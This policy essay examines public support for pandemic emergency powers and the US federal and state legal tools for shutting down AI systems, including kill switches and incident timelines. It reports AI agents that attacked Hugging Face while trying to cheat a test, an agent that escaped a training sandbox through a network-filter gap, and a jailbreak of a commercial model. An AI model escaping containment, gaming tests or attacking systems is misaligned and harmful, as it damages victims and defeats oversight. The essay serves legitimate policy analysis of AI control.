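In an online YouGov poll of 1,134 adult citizens on 3–5 March 2025, 71 percent thought that mandating work from home where possible had been the right decision, and 70 percent said the same of social distancing, 68 percent of indoor masks and 60 percent of closing schools. Only 47 percent thought closing nonessential businesses had been right, while 34 percent thought it had been wrong. Approval of the school closures had risen from 51 percent a year earlier, and of the business closures from 40 percent. The margin of error was about four points, so these rises are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

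An April 2024 poll of voters seems to contradict this, but it covered how the measures had affected them, not whether they thought the measures were the right decision. Voters mostly described the effects as negative, including 64 percent of those whom school closures had affected personally (Deseret News, 2024). A parent can believe that closing the schools harmed her children and also that it was the right decision in March 2020.

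Results differ much more between the parties than between the polls. The party figures come from the YouGov poll and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on COVID-19 risk and the country’s response to health emergencies* (2025), which counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| View | Survey | All (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should have been fewer restrictions locally | Pew Research Center | 38 | 62 | 15 |
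| Local hospitals responded well | Pew Research Center | 78 | 71 | 87 |
| Public health officials responded well | Pew Research Center | 56 | 35 | 79 |
| Donald Trump responded well | Pew Research Center | 38 | 67 | 10 |
| Joe Biden responded well | Pew Research Center | 40 | 14 | 68 |
| Closing nonessential businesses was right | YouGov | 47 | 29 | 73 |
| Requiring masks indoors was right | YouGov | 68 | 46 | 89 |
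| Favour requiring masks in a future pandemic | YouGov | 58 | 33 | 83 |
| Favour requiring vaccination in a future pandemic | YouGov | 43 | 24 | 71 |

According to Pew, most Republicans and most Democrats agreed with the first limits on gatherings and nonessential businesses, but Republicans grew more critical as the months passed.

Americans also seem willing to accept many of the same measures again. In the YouGov poll, 55 percent would favour banning large indoor events in another serious pandemic, and 55 percent would favour remote schooling, up from 46 percent in August 2022. Required vaccination, the most intrusive measure on YouGov's list, did not have majority support.

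### Trust in health officials

Americans' opinion of public health officials fell further than their opinion of the restrictions those officials recommended. In March 2020, 79 percent told Pew Research Center that public health officials such as those at the CDC were doing an excellent or good job. That share had fallen to 54 percent by September 2022 and had barely recovered by October 2024, when it was 56 percent. Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose positive ratings of health officials dropped 58 points between spring 2020 and the start of 2022.

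Confidence in scientists fell less. The share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023. Among Republicans, it fell from 85 to 61 percent.

Some of the damage may have come from how officials communicated. About two years into the pandemic, 60 percent of adults said changes in official recommendations had confused them. Around the pandemic's fifth anniversary, Axios (2025) reported that, in its poll with Ipsos, trust in the government was down and most Americans said the government did not prioritize the public's health.

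Distrust of officials did not always mean rejection of the measures they had asked for. More people in 2025 thought the mask rules had been right than had thought in October 2024 that health officials had done a good job. In the October survey, 61 percent expected the public health system to deal well with a future emergency, though Republicans were evenly divided.

### Votes on emergency powers

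On 18 May 2021, Pennsylvanians became the first voters in the country to curb their governor's emergency powers, Levy and Rubinkam (2021) reported in *Pennsylvania voters impose new limits on governor's powers*. They approved two amendments that limited emergency declarations to 21 days and let legislators end them without the governor's approval.

Each amendment won about 54 percent in the unofficial count. WHYY's *Pa. voters give legislature more power to override governor during emergency declarations* notes that ballot questions in Pennsylvania almost always pass, so 54 percent is a fairly weak result. Two less controversial measures on the same ballot won by 71 to 29 and 72 to 28, according to Ballotpedia, about 17 points more than the emergency questions. Turnout was also low, with just over two million of the state's nearly nine million registered voters taking part in the primary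 election.

The question's wording probably pushed voters towards no, against the habit of voting yes. According to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Question 1, Legislative Resolution to Extend or Terminate Emergency Declaration Amendment*, voters read that the first amendment would let legislators act by simple majority, "thereby removing the existing check and balance" of sending their resolution to the governor. Governor Wolf's own administration had drafted the question. Nobody can say how much the wording or the habit affected the result.

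The vote is the best evidence that some of the public wanted legislators to have more say, since that is what the questions literally asked. But Republican legislators angry at Wolf had put them on the ballot, and a voter who simply wanted to punish him, or to reopen the bars, had every reason to vote yes too. (The bars might have been disappointed. According to Hughes (2021), in *Voters back curtailing Wolf’s emergency powers in win for GOP lawmakers*, Wolf's administration maintained that the health secretary could order closures without any disaster declaration.)

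In November 2022, voters in Kentucky and Arkansas rejected amendments that would have let legislators call themselves into special session, while Idaho's voters narrowly approved one. Disputes over the pandemic had helped prompt these amendments, though none applied only to emergencies. On the same day, Whitmer won re-election in Michigan by more than ten points and Mike DeWine won in Ohio by about 25. Abortion and the economy mattered far more in those races than the governors' 2020 orders, so the results show only that closing businesses did not prevent re-election.

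### Experiments on rule by executive order

Surveys and votes can't show whether people were reacting to an order's content or to the way an executive imposed it. Researchers can test this in an experiment by describing the same policy to everyone and randomly varying who they say enacted it.

For *Executive Power in Crisis* (2021), Lowande and Rogowski surveyed an online sample of more than 8,000 US adults on 30 March 2020. They asked about eleven policies, from interest-free loans for businesses to a ban on travel between states. Half the policy descriptions began with "President Trump signed an executive order", while the other half described a law passed by Trump and Republicans in Congress.

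The difference was close to zero. Eight of the eleven policies were slightly more popular as executive orders and three were slightly less popular. The largest gap, five points in favour of the executive order, was for making companies produce medical supplies at government-set prices. Leaders of both parties wanted Trump to use his powers to do that at the time. After a correction for testing multiple policies, no other gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. People in places with more cases or deaths were no more tolerant of executive orders than people elsewhere. Democrats did not rate a policy lower because a Republican president had imposed it alone, though party strongly predicted whether people liked the policies themselves.

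About a third of the sample supported delaying the November 2020 election, and about a third supported dissolving Congress until its members could meet safely. Nobody had proposed doing either without a legal basis, but the answers suggest that constitutional procedure was not people's main concern that month.

Lowande and Rogowski suggest that Americans may have become willing to let a president act alone in a crisis, or may have stopped thinking about procedure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody in it compared an executive order with a law that both parties had backed, because the researchers had both versions name Trump and imply Republican support to keep party constant.

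For *COVID-19 and Support for Executive Aggrandizement*, Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin (2022) surveyed 2,322 Canadians outside Quebec between 16 and 28 May 2020. One experiment described a provincial premier who wanted either to continue a lockdown or to reopen businesses, over the provincial legislature's objections, and asked whether the premier should shut down the legislature and go ahead. Among people who wanted lockdowns to last until there was a vaccine, 86 percent said yes when the premier wanted to continue the lockdown. Among those who wanted lockdowns ended at once, 64 percent said yes when the premier wanted to reopen businesses. The premier's party made no significant difference, even when it was the respondent's own.

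In another experiment, the same people chose between pairs of invented candidates for Parliament, whose age, party, lockdown policy and respect for Parliament or the courts varied at random. Candidates were seven percentage points less likely to win a respondent's vote if they thought a prime minister should shut down an obstructive Parliament, and six points less likely if they would ignore court rulings. Candidates who would keep lockdowns until deaths fell gained 28 points over those who would end them immediately.

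Respondents valued the legislature when they didn't have to give up their preferred lockdown policy to protect it. When both candidates shared a respondent's view on lockdowns, only 40 percent chose the one who would shut down Parliament. When only that candidate shared it, 76 percent did.

The survey used invented premiers and candidates, and it is easier to accept closing a legislature in a hypothetical case than in a real one. It also took place only about two months into the pandemic.

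### Experiments on giving up rights

For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues gathered about 550,000 responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021 to study how much freedom people would trade for safety. Their main question asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, their agreement that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" for the health of society. Early in the pandemic, about 61 percent of Americans answered 6 or above, which the researchers counted as willing, compared with more than 80 percent of Chinese respondents and 42 percent of Japanese respondents.

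They then tested whether fear was driving the answers. In a separate survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, they showed a random half of the respondents outside China an explanation of exponential spread, pictures of overwhelmed hospitals, and a description of how distancing could help. The material made people more worried, which let the researchers estimate the effect of worry itself. An increase in worry of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an averagely worried person and someone more worried than five in six people, raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 percentage points and support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures by about 14 points. The material alone almost certainly changed people's answers less, because these estimates are for a large rise in worry.

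A second method, based on deaths in a respondent's own region, gave a similar result. Worry rose when regional deaths rose, and the same increase in worry went with a 10.5-point rise in willingness. Willingness fell as cases dropped in the spring of 2020, by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June.

People whose own party was in power were only four points more willing to give up rights than others. Poorer people were less willing than richer people. Black Americans were eight points less willing than white Americans, even though the virus was hitting Black communities harder. Alsan and colleagues connect this reluctance to the long struggle for those rights.

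People who say they are willing to obey may not do so, but the researchers checked the answers against behaviour. People worried by the material were more interested in downloading a contact-tracing app. In a follow-up study, people's answers also matched their choices about whether to promote petitions against lockdowns and vaccine mandates.

### Measures, officeholders and the missing legislature

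The data best support the explanation that people who objected to pandemic emergency powers were mostly objecting to the measures taken under them. In 2025, approval of mask requirements was 21 points higher than approval of business closures, even though the same governors imposed both, usually under the same declaration. In the Canadian experiment, lockdown policy affected votes about four times as much as contempt for Parliament did.

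Fear of the virus probably also explains part of the gap between the parties. In July 2020, 85 percent of Democrats but only 46 percent of Republicans called the coronavirus a major threat to the population's health, according to Pew Research Center. If worry makes people accept restrictions, as Alsan and colleagues found, then less worried people would be expected to resist them, whoever gave the orders.

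Dislike of the officeholder clearly shapes how people judge individual leaders. Republicans and Democrats rate Trump and Biden in almost exactly opposite ways. It explains much less about people's views of the restrictions themselves. Democrats supported restrictions more strongly than Republicans throughout 2020, even though Trump was president, and Alsan and colleagues found Democrats much more willing to give up rights while he was still in office.

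The reasons for Republicans' views are less clear. Their rating of health officials fell sharply between spring 2020 and early 2022, but the presidency changed hands during that period, so the fall could reflect dislike of Biden's administration, weariness after two years of restrictions, or both. A better test would compare Republicans under Republican governors with those under Democratic ones, since governors issued most of the orders, but the published results of these surveys don't include that comparison. Ohio's Republican legislators did override a governor of their own party, which hints that partisanship wasn't the only cause.

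The evidence is weakest that people disliked rule without the legislature, but the data are also poorest on this question. Lowande and Rogowski found no penalty for acting alone, and Gidengil and colleagues found a small one. But both studies took place in the pandemic's first months, and state legislatures passed most of the laws curtailing emergency powers in 2021, when some emergencies were a year old. Earlier research reviewed by Lowande and Rogowski found that in ordinary times Americans do rate presidents lower for bypassing Congress. That penalty may have vanished in March 2020 because the danger seemed urgent, then returned as the urgency faded. The Pennsylvania vote, held fourteen months into Wolf's emergency, fits this explanation, but it could equally have been a protest against Wolf or his closures.

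## Which legal powers could stop an AI system today

The argument about emergency powers depends partly on two legal claims. The first is that a fast-moving AI incident would call for the powers that legislatures and courts cut back after 2020, and the second is that the new limits would constrain officials when they needed to act. The closest real case casts doubt on both. In June 2026, the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours without declaring an emergency.

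### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend their software. Within days the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, and had used the model to find software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

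The two sides disagree about what came next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that turned up a handful of minor flaws, all already known.

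At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

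Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Lutnick had named a danger in general terms. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports he feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

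Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him crediting "significant progress" in the talks. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. It also tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right,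 the order removed very little hacking ability from the world. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evidence.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used export control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. It covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The bureau usually changes its rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. In August 2022 the bureau used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. They thought at the time that the Commerce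 Department could in theory extend export licensing from AI chips to AI models.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly routine for chip equipment, but that nobody had seen one this broad.

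The main legal weakness is that using Fable may not count as an "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't release it. Three earlier advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have that power.

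The government has two possible replies. Rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow release. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a hacking tool. The second reply is better, but it covers only dangerous answers, so a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Fable's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

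The order also went much further than the regulation, which focuses on China, Russia and similar countries, because it covered every foreigner, including Canadians. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that orders issued by letter don't require one.

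Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible three days after the letter arrived. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called that authority novel and uncertain, and its argument about ordinary users is more persuasive than his. A control on the weights alone would have a firm legal basis, but it would not have affected Fable's customers and would have shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem.

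The order ended after 18 days without any court ruling on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its claim that the order exceeded the 2018 act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. By contrast, courts ruled on most of the pandemic orders while they were in force or soon afterwards.

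The federal government can already quickly stop the public from using a model, provided the developer is known and obeys. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls those tools blunt and wants proportionate remedies when testers find a problem.

The tool's larger defect in a loss-of-control incident is that limiting who may use a model does not control what the model does inside its developer's laboratory. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, some of them running on GPT-5.6, did so from OpenAI's own test environment.

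### Other federal powers

In a 2024 memorandum, Bullock and colleagues reviewed the other candidate statutes and concluded that the president could not use existing law to build a full licensing system for AI. Stopping one system in an emergency is a smaller task, but the same statutes look fairly ill-suited to that too.

Once the president has declared a national emergency, IEEPA lets him prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The tariff ruling did not affect that core power. A president could use it to stop an AI company from serving foreign customers, or to stop a foreign company from renting American computing power. The Treasury already uses the act to ban some cloud services to Russia, so under this act the government would not have to argue that a service is an export. But the act exempts "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights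 or answers qualify. A bigger obstacle is that the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. In July the developer and the victim were both American companies, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The act would fit better if the agents had copied themselves to servers overseas, but those machines would be outside American control.

The Defense Production Act is a law for making companies produce things, and during COVID-19 the government used it to get more masks and ventilators made. An order to stop an AI system would therefore have to be framed as an urgent order for something else. The act lets the president make companies put government contracts first. Its allocations power also lets him distribute materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence, which official guidance interprets to include responding to cyberattacks. Bullock and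 colleagues imagine the government ordering a company to work on something other than a dangerous model, or letting only licensed companies have scarce chips. They add that this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and that no president has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War.

Section 705 of the act might be more useful. It lets the president demand information from companies by subpoena or regulation, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests. The government might have traced July's attack sooner by sending such a demand to the few companies able to run such agents, though OpenAI might at first have sincerely denied involvement. All of this assumes Congress extended the act past its September expiry date.

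On paper, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down an AI system. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The memorandum suggests this power might extend to computers and servers, since they also emit radiation. The statute's wording makes that doubtful, because it covers only devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress was worried that enemy bombers would home in on transmitters. A separate subsection lets the president close wire communication facilities, a term that better fits a data centre's network links, but only in a war or under threat of one. Bullock and colleagues thought the section unlikely to be used. A president who used it against an AI company would invite the objection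 that defeated the tariffs, that he was claiming an enormous power from old wording meant for something else.

### Section 202(c) and the power supply

Without a law about AI, an official might turn to electricity law, since every data centre needs a great deal of power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders in wartime, or when a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, or "other causes" create an emergency. The secretary can then require whatever generation, delivery or transmission of power he judges will best meet the emergency.

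The Trump administration has used section 202(c) far more than its predecessors, including to keep Michigan's J.H. Campbell coal plant running. The Department of Energy's running list, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), had reached number 48 by 18 September 2026. Some of the orders concern data centres, including one on 24 January that let Texas's grid operator tell them and other large customers to start their backup generators as a last resort before blackouts (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

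In May the Department of Energy gave similar permission to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reports that PJM asked on a Sunday and received an answer within the week. During a heat wave that summer, PJM requested an extension of another such order on 3 July, and the energy secretary signed the department's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) the same day. The order ran for four days and exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and similar facilities.

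These orders are quick, but they would not stop an AI system. They move a data centre from the grid to its own generators so that other customers have power, and the computers keep running. The actions listed in the statute all concern supplying power, so an official who wanted to cut off an AI system's electricity would have to present the order as a way of meeting a shortage.

The D.C. Circuit has since rejected the broadest reading of section 202(c). In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on 11 September 2026, it ruled against the department over the Campbell plant. The court held that the section applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply that needs immediate action by the department itself instead of the states. Judge Cornelia Pillard relied on the section's wording and on nearly a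 century in which states have decided which power plants open and close. She noted that earlier administrations had used the section for short crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's warning that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions". The section might still apply to a rogue AI system attacking the grid, but it would not apply to one attacking a bank.

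The ruling came more than fifteen months after the order, and the plant ran in the meantime. The department also kept issuing such orders, including one to keep a coal unit available in Colorado that took effect on 27 September.

### What the states have

States regulate the sale of electricity to final customers, so a state has a better claim than the federal government to cut off a data centre's supply. Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, which the big AI data centres easily exceed. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator is cutting off customers to keep the system from collapsing. The grid operator can also have large customers switch to backup generators or reduce their use.

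Texas can therefore cut grid power to new data centres remotely, but the law allows this only in an electricity shortage. The governor could try to do so in an AI emergency by invoking his disaster powers, much as he used a hurricane statute against COVID-19 in 2020. He would also need to deal with the backup generators, which keep the machines running when grid power is cut.

An attorney general can sue without any emergency. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The curtailment laws don't restrict such suits, because they limit governors and health officials, and a state that wins can get an injunction with no expiry date. But California sued four months after the attack, and the state would not have known whom to sue while the attack was under way.

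Thirty-five state constitutions also contain "continuity of government" clauses, which states copied from a federal template during the Cold War. They typically let the legislature fill vacant offices and take other measures to keep the state running after an enemy attack. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argued in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) that these clauses deserve attention because the pandemic shifted authority from governors to legislatures. He also expects AI to make disorder in the states more likely. Legislatures have hardly ever invoked the clauses, so no court has said what triggers them or how much power they give. The clauses would help a state government survive an AI disaster and might support emergency legislation during one, but they are poorly suited to shutting down an AI system in the first hours because the legislature has to meet first.

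### Three governors and a data centre

That leaves the governor's all-hazards powers, the ones legislatures curtailed. Suppose AI agents running in a private data centre are breaking into hospital computers across the state, and surgeons have started cancelling operations. The governor wants the building disconnected tonight, but the data centre's owner wants to wait until it knows which customer's machines are responsible.

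Pennsylvania's emergency law covers man-made disasters, including industrial accidents, power failures and other man-made conditions that threaten serious harm. This would include hospitals losing their computers. The governor would find it somewhat harder to command the AI system's owner, because the law has no clause on closing businesses or cutting off power. It does let the governor control who occupies premises in a disaster area and commandeer private property when necessary. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (April 2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted the power over premises as authority for closing most of the state's businesses. Emptying a data centre of people doesn't stop the computers, though, so the governor would probably need to commandeer the building or its electrical equipment.

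Ohio is more difficult. Its emergency management law defines a disaster as widespread or severe harm, actual or imminent, from a natural phenomenon or "act of a human". Autonomous agents are neither, so the governor's lawyers would have to argue that the disaster results from the act of the person who started them. That argument is reasonable, but the owner could contest it. The same chapter has a broader definition of "hazard" that includes technological events. Even if the emergency declaration is valid, the chapter mostly organises public agencies and gives the governor no power as explicit as Pennsylvania's power to commandeer. In 2020 Ohio closed businesses through its health department under an old disease statute, which would not help against an AI system. An Ohio governor would do better to ask the attorney general to seek an injunction.

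Florida's governor is in the strongest position of the three. Florida law expressly recognises a "technological emergency", meaning one caused by a technological failure or accident. The governor may commandeer private property, subject to compensation, and limit or suspend electric power distribution and other utility services. The governor could therefore order the utility to cut the power without dealing with the data centre's owner, and then take control of the generators.

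| State | Does "disaster" cover it? | Can the governor command the owner? | Limits on day 1 | Limits on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Yes, as a man-made disaster | Probably, by commandeering | Legislature can end the emergency by simple majority | Emergency lapsed after day 21 unless the legislature extended it |
| Ohio | Arguable | Doubtful | None that applies before the legislature meets | The 90-day limit has not yet run out |
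| Florida | Yes, as a technological emergency | Yes, and the utility too | Legislature can cancel the order | Same; the governor can renew alone after 60 days |

Nothing in the table prevents an order on the first night unless a hostile legislature is already in session. Ohio's governor has the least power of the three because the old statute gave him little even before the post-2020 limits. Pennsylvania is the only one of the three states where a post-2020 limit changes the outcome by day 30. Even there, three weeks is enough time for the attorney general to seek an injunction that would outlast the emergency, assuming the state can prove its case by then.

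Florida's counties would have less room to act than its governor because of the seven-day limit on their orders. Acting would also be harder in some other states. A Kansas governor could face the 72-hour hearing, and in North Carolina, Council of State members from the opposing party could hold up some of the strongest orders on the first night.

The hospital example is deliberately severe. July's attack on Hugging Face, which did only modest damage, would probably not have met the threshold of serious or widespread harm in any of the three states while it was happening. A governor who waited for the harm to become obvious would be on safe legal ground but would respond late.

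### What the company could argue

The owner's lawyers would also invoke the federal Constitution, most obviously by claiming that the state took private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Such a claim rarely stops an order, because the usual remedy is payment. The Pennsylvania court rejected one in *DeVito*, reasoning that the closures were temporary and protected the public. A governor who orders a data centre to shut down for a week would have a good chance of the same result.

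When a state commandeers property, however, it occupies the property itself, and both Florida's and Pennsylvania's laws provide for compensation. The more certain a governor wants to be that the machines are off, the more likely the state is to owe compensation, which could be large for modern AI hardware.

A free speech claim can block a government order. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software, treating the source code as protected expression. Bullock and colleagues think model weights are easier to restrict than source code, since weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. The government could also rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop being used for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order to shut down a data centre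 because its machines are attacking hospitals looks similar.

The legal position looks quite different if the company can show that officials were punishing it for its opinions, and Anthropic has already won on that ground in another dispute. In February and March 2026 President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Her Northern District of California opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

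The ruling matters for emergencies because it came from the same feud. When the export letter arrived in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated it and said he had been right to expel Anthropic earlier. If the export case had reached a judge, the company's customers could have cited his remarks. An official who has publicly quarrelled with an AI developer will find it harder to defend even a justified shutdown order against it.

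Finally, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI that would displace a governor's emergency powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, but an executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute. State powers over electricity are fairly safe from being overridden, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell plant strengthens the states' position. States have a weaker case for orders that reach beyond a data center. If a governor ordered a company to switch off a model everywhere, the order would regulate business in the other 49 states, and a court might well rule that only the federal government can do that.

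The federal government could also insist that the machines stay on if the data centre's owner were filling a priority order under the Defense Production Act or running the military's own systems. The governor would almost certainly lose that conflict.

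## How fast a lawful order could take effect

Even if a governor may lawfully shut down a data centre on the first night, people still have to detect the incident, agree that it is serious enough to act on, find someone with authority over the system, issue the order, get it obeyed and defend it in court. Recent incidents show how long most of these steps take. Signing the order is among the quickest, and the longest delays tend to come before any official knows about the incident.

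### Noticing the incident and reporting it

The AI escape with the best-recorded timing so far happened inside OpenAI on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes it, based on the company's incident report. An agent in a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running models, found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

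In July the same company took 12 days to find the evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The 12-minute and 12-day figures both come from one well-funded developer in one summer, so planning around the shorter one would be unwise.

Officials mostly depend on the AI company to tell them about an incident. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's 15 days would have run from 20 July to 4 August, three weeks after the attack peaked.

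The company might not have had to report at all. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether July's agents fit it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less time to report, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A proposed 48-hour rule in California would come close to those deadlines.

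Companies can also publish voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These are useful to researchers but came too late for anyone who might have wanted to intervene. OpenAI was faster with the September escape, publishing its account five days later.

### Agreeing that it is an emergency

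Somani and colleagues found that nobody had set a clear threshold for an emergency response to a loss of control. Developers have their own thresholds, but OpenAI's experience shows how hard these are to apply. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" its Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI was uncertain even though it had written the threshold and could test the model as much as it liked, and a governor's staff would have neither advantage.

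An incident is easier to judge than a capability because its effects are visible, as when a hospital's computers stop working. But an official who waits for an incident can act only after harm has occurred. Governor Shapiro declared a disaster the day after a motorway collapsed in Philadelphia in 2023, when the damage was obvious without expert advice. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic came three days after the company released the models, over a danger that the public couldn't see and the company disputed.

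Having the legal power in hand doesn't guarantee a quick decision either, as Britain's late lockdown in March 2020 showed.

### Finding someone who can obey

Once an official has decided to act, the paperwork can be done very quickly. In July 2026 the energy secretary signed an order for the grid operator PJM on the day PJM asked for it. It helped that PJM had written the request and knew what it wanted. An official dealing with a rogue AI system would first have to work out who the order should be addressed to.

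Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how people can interrupt an AI system at several levels, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software and network connections through which it acts. The party with technical control at each level may not be the system's developer or owner. Each level offers both narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

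The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account or block the address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may need several broad measures at once, and someone to coordinate the companies involved. Feldgoise and colleagues think an order has to answer these questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
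- What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that would stop it?
- Who controls that measure, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, and a diagram in the control room shows the answers to the first three questions. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have answered even the first question, and for most of the attack OpenAI's own staff couldn't either.

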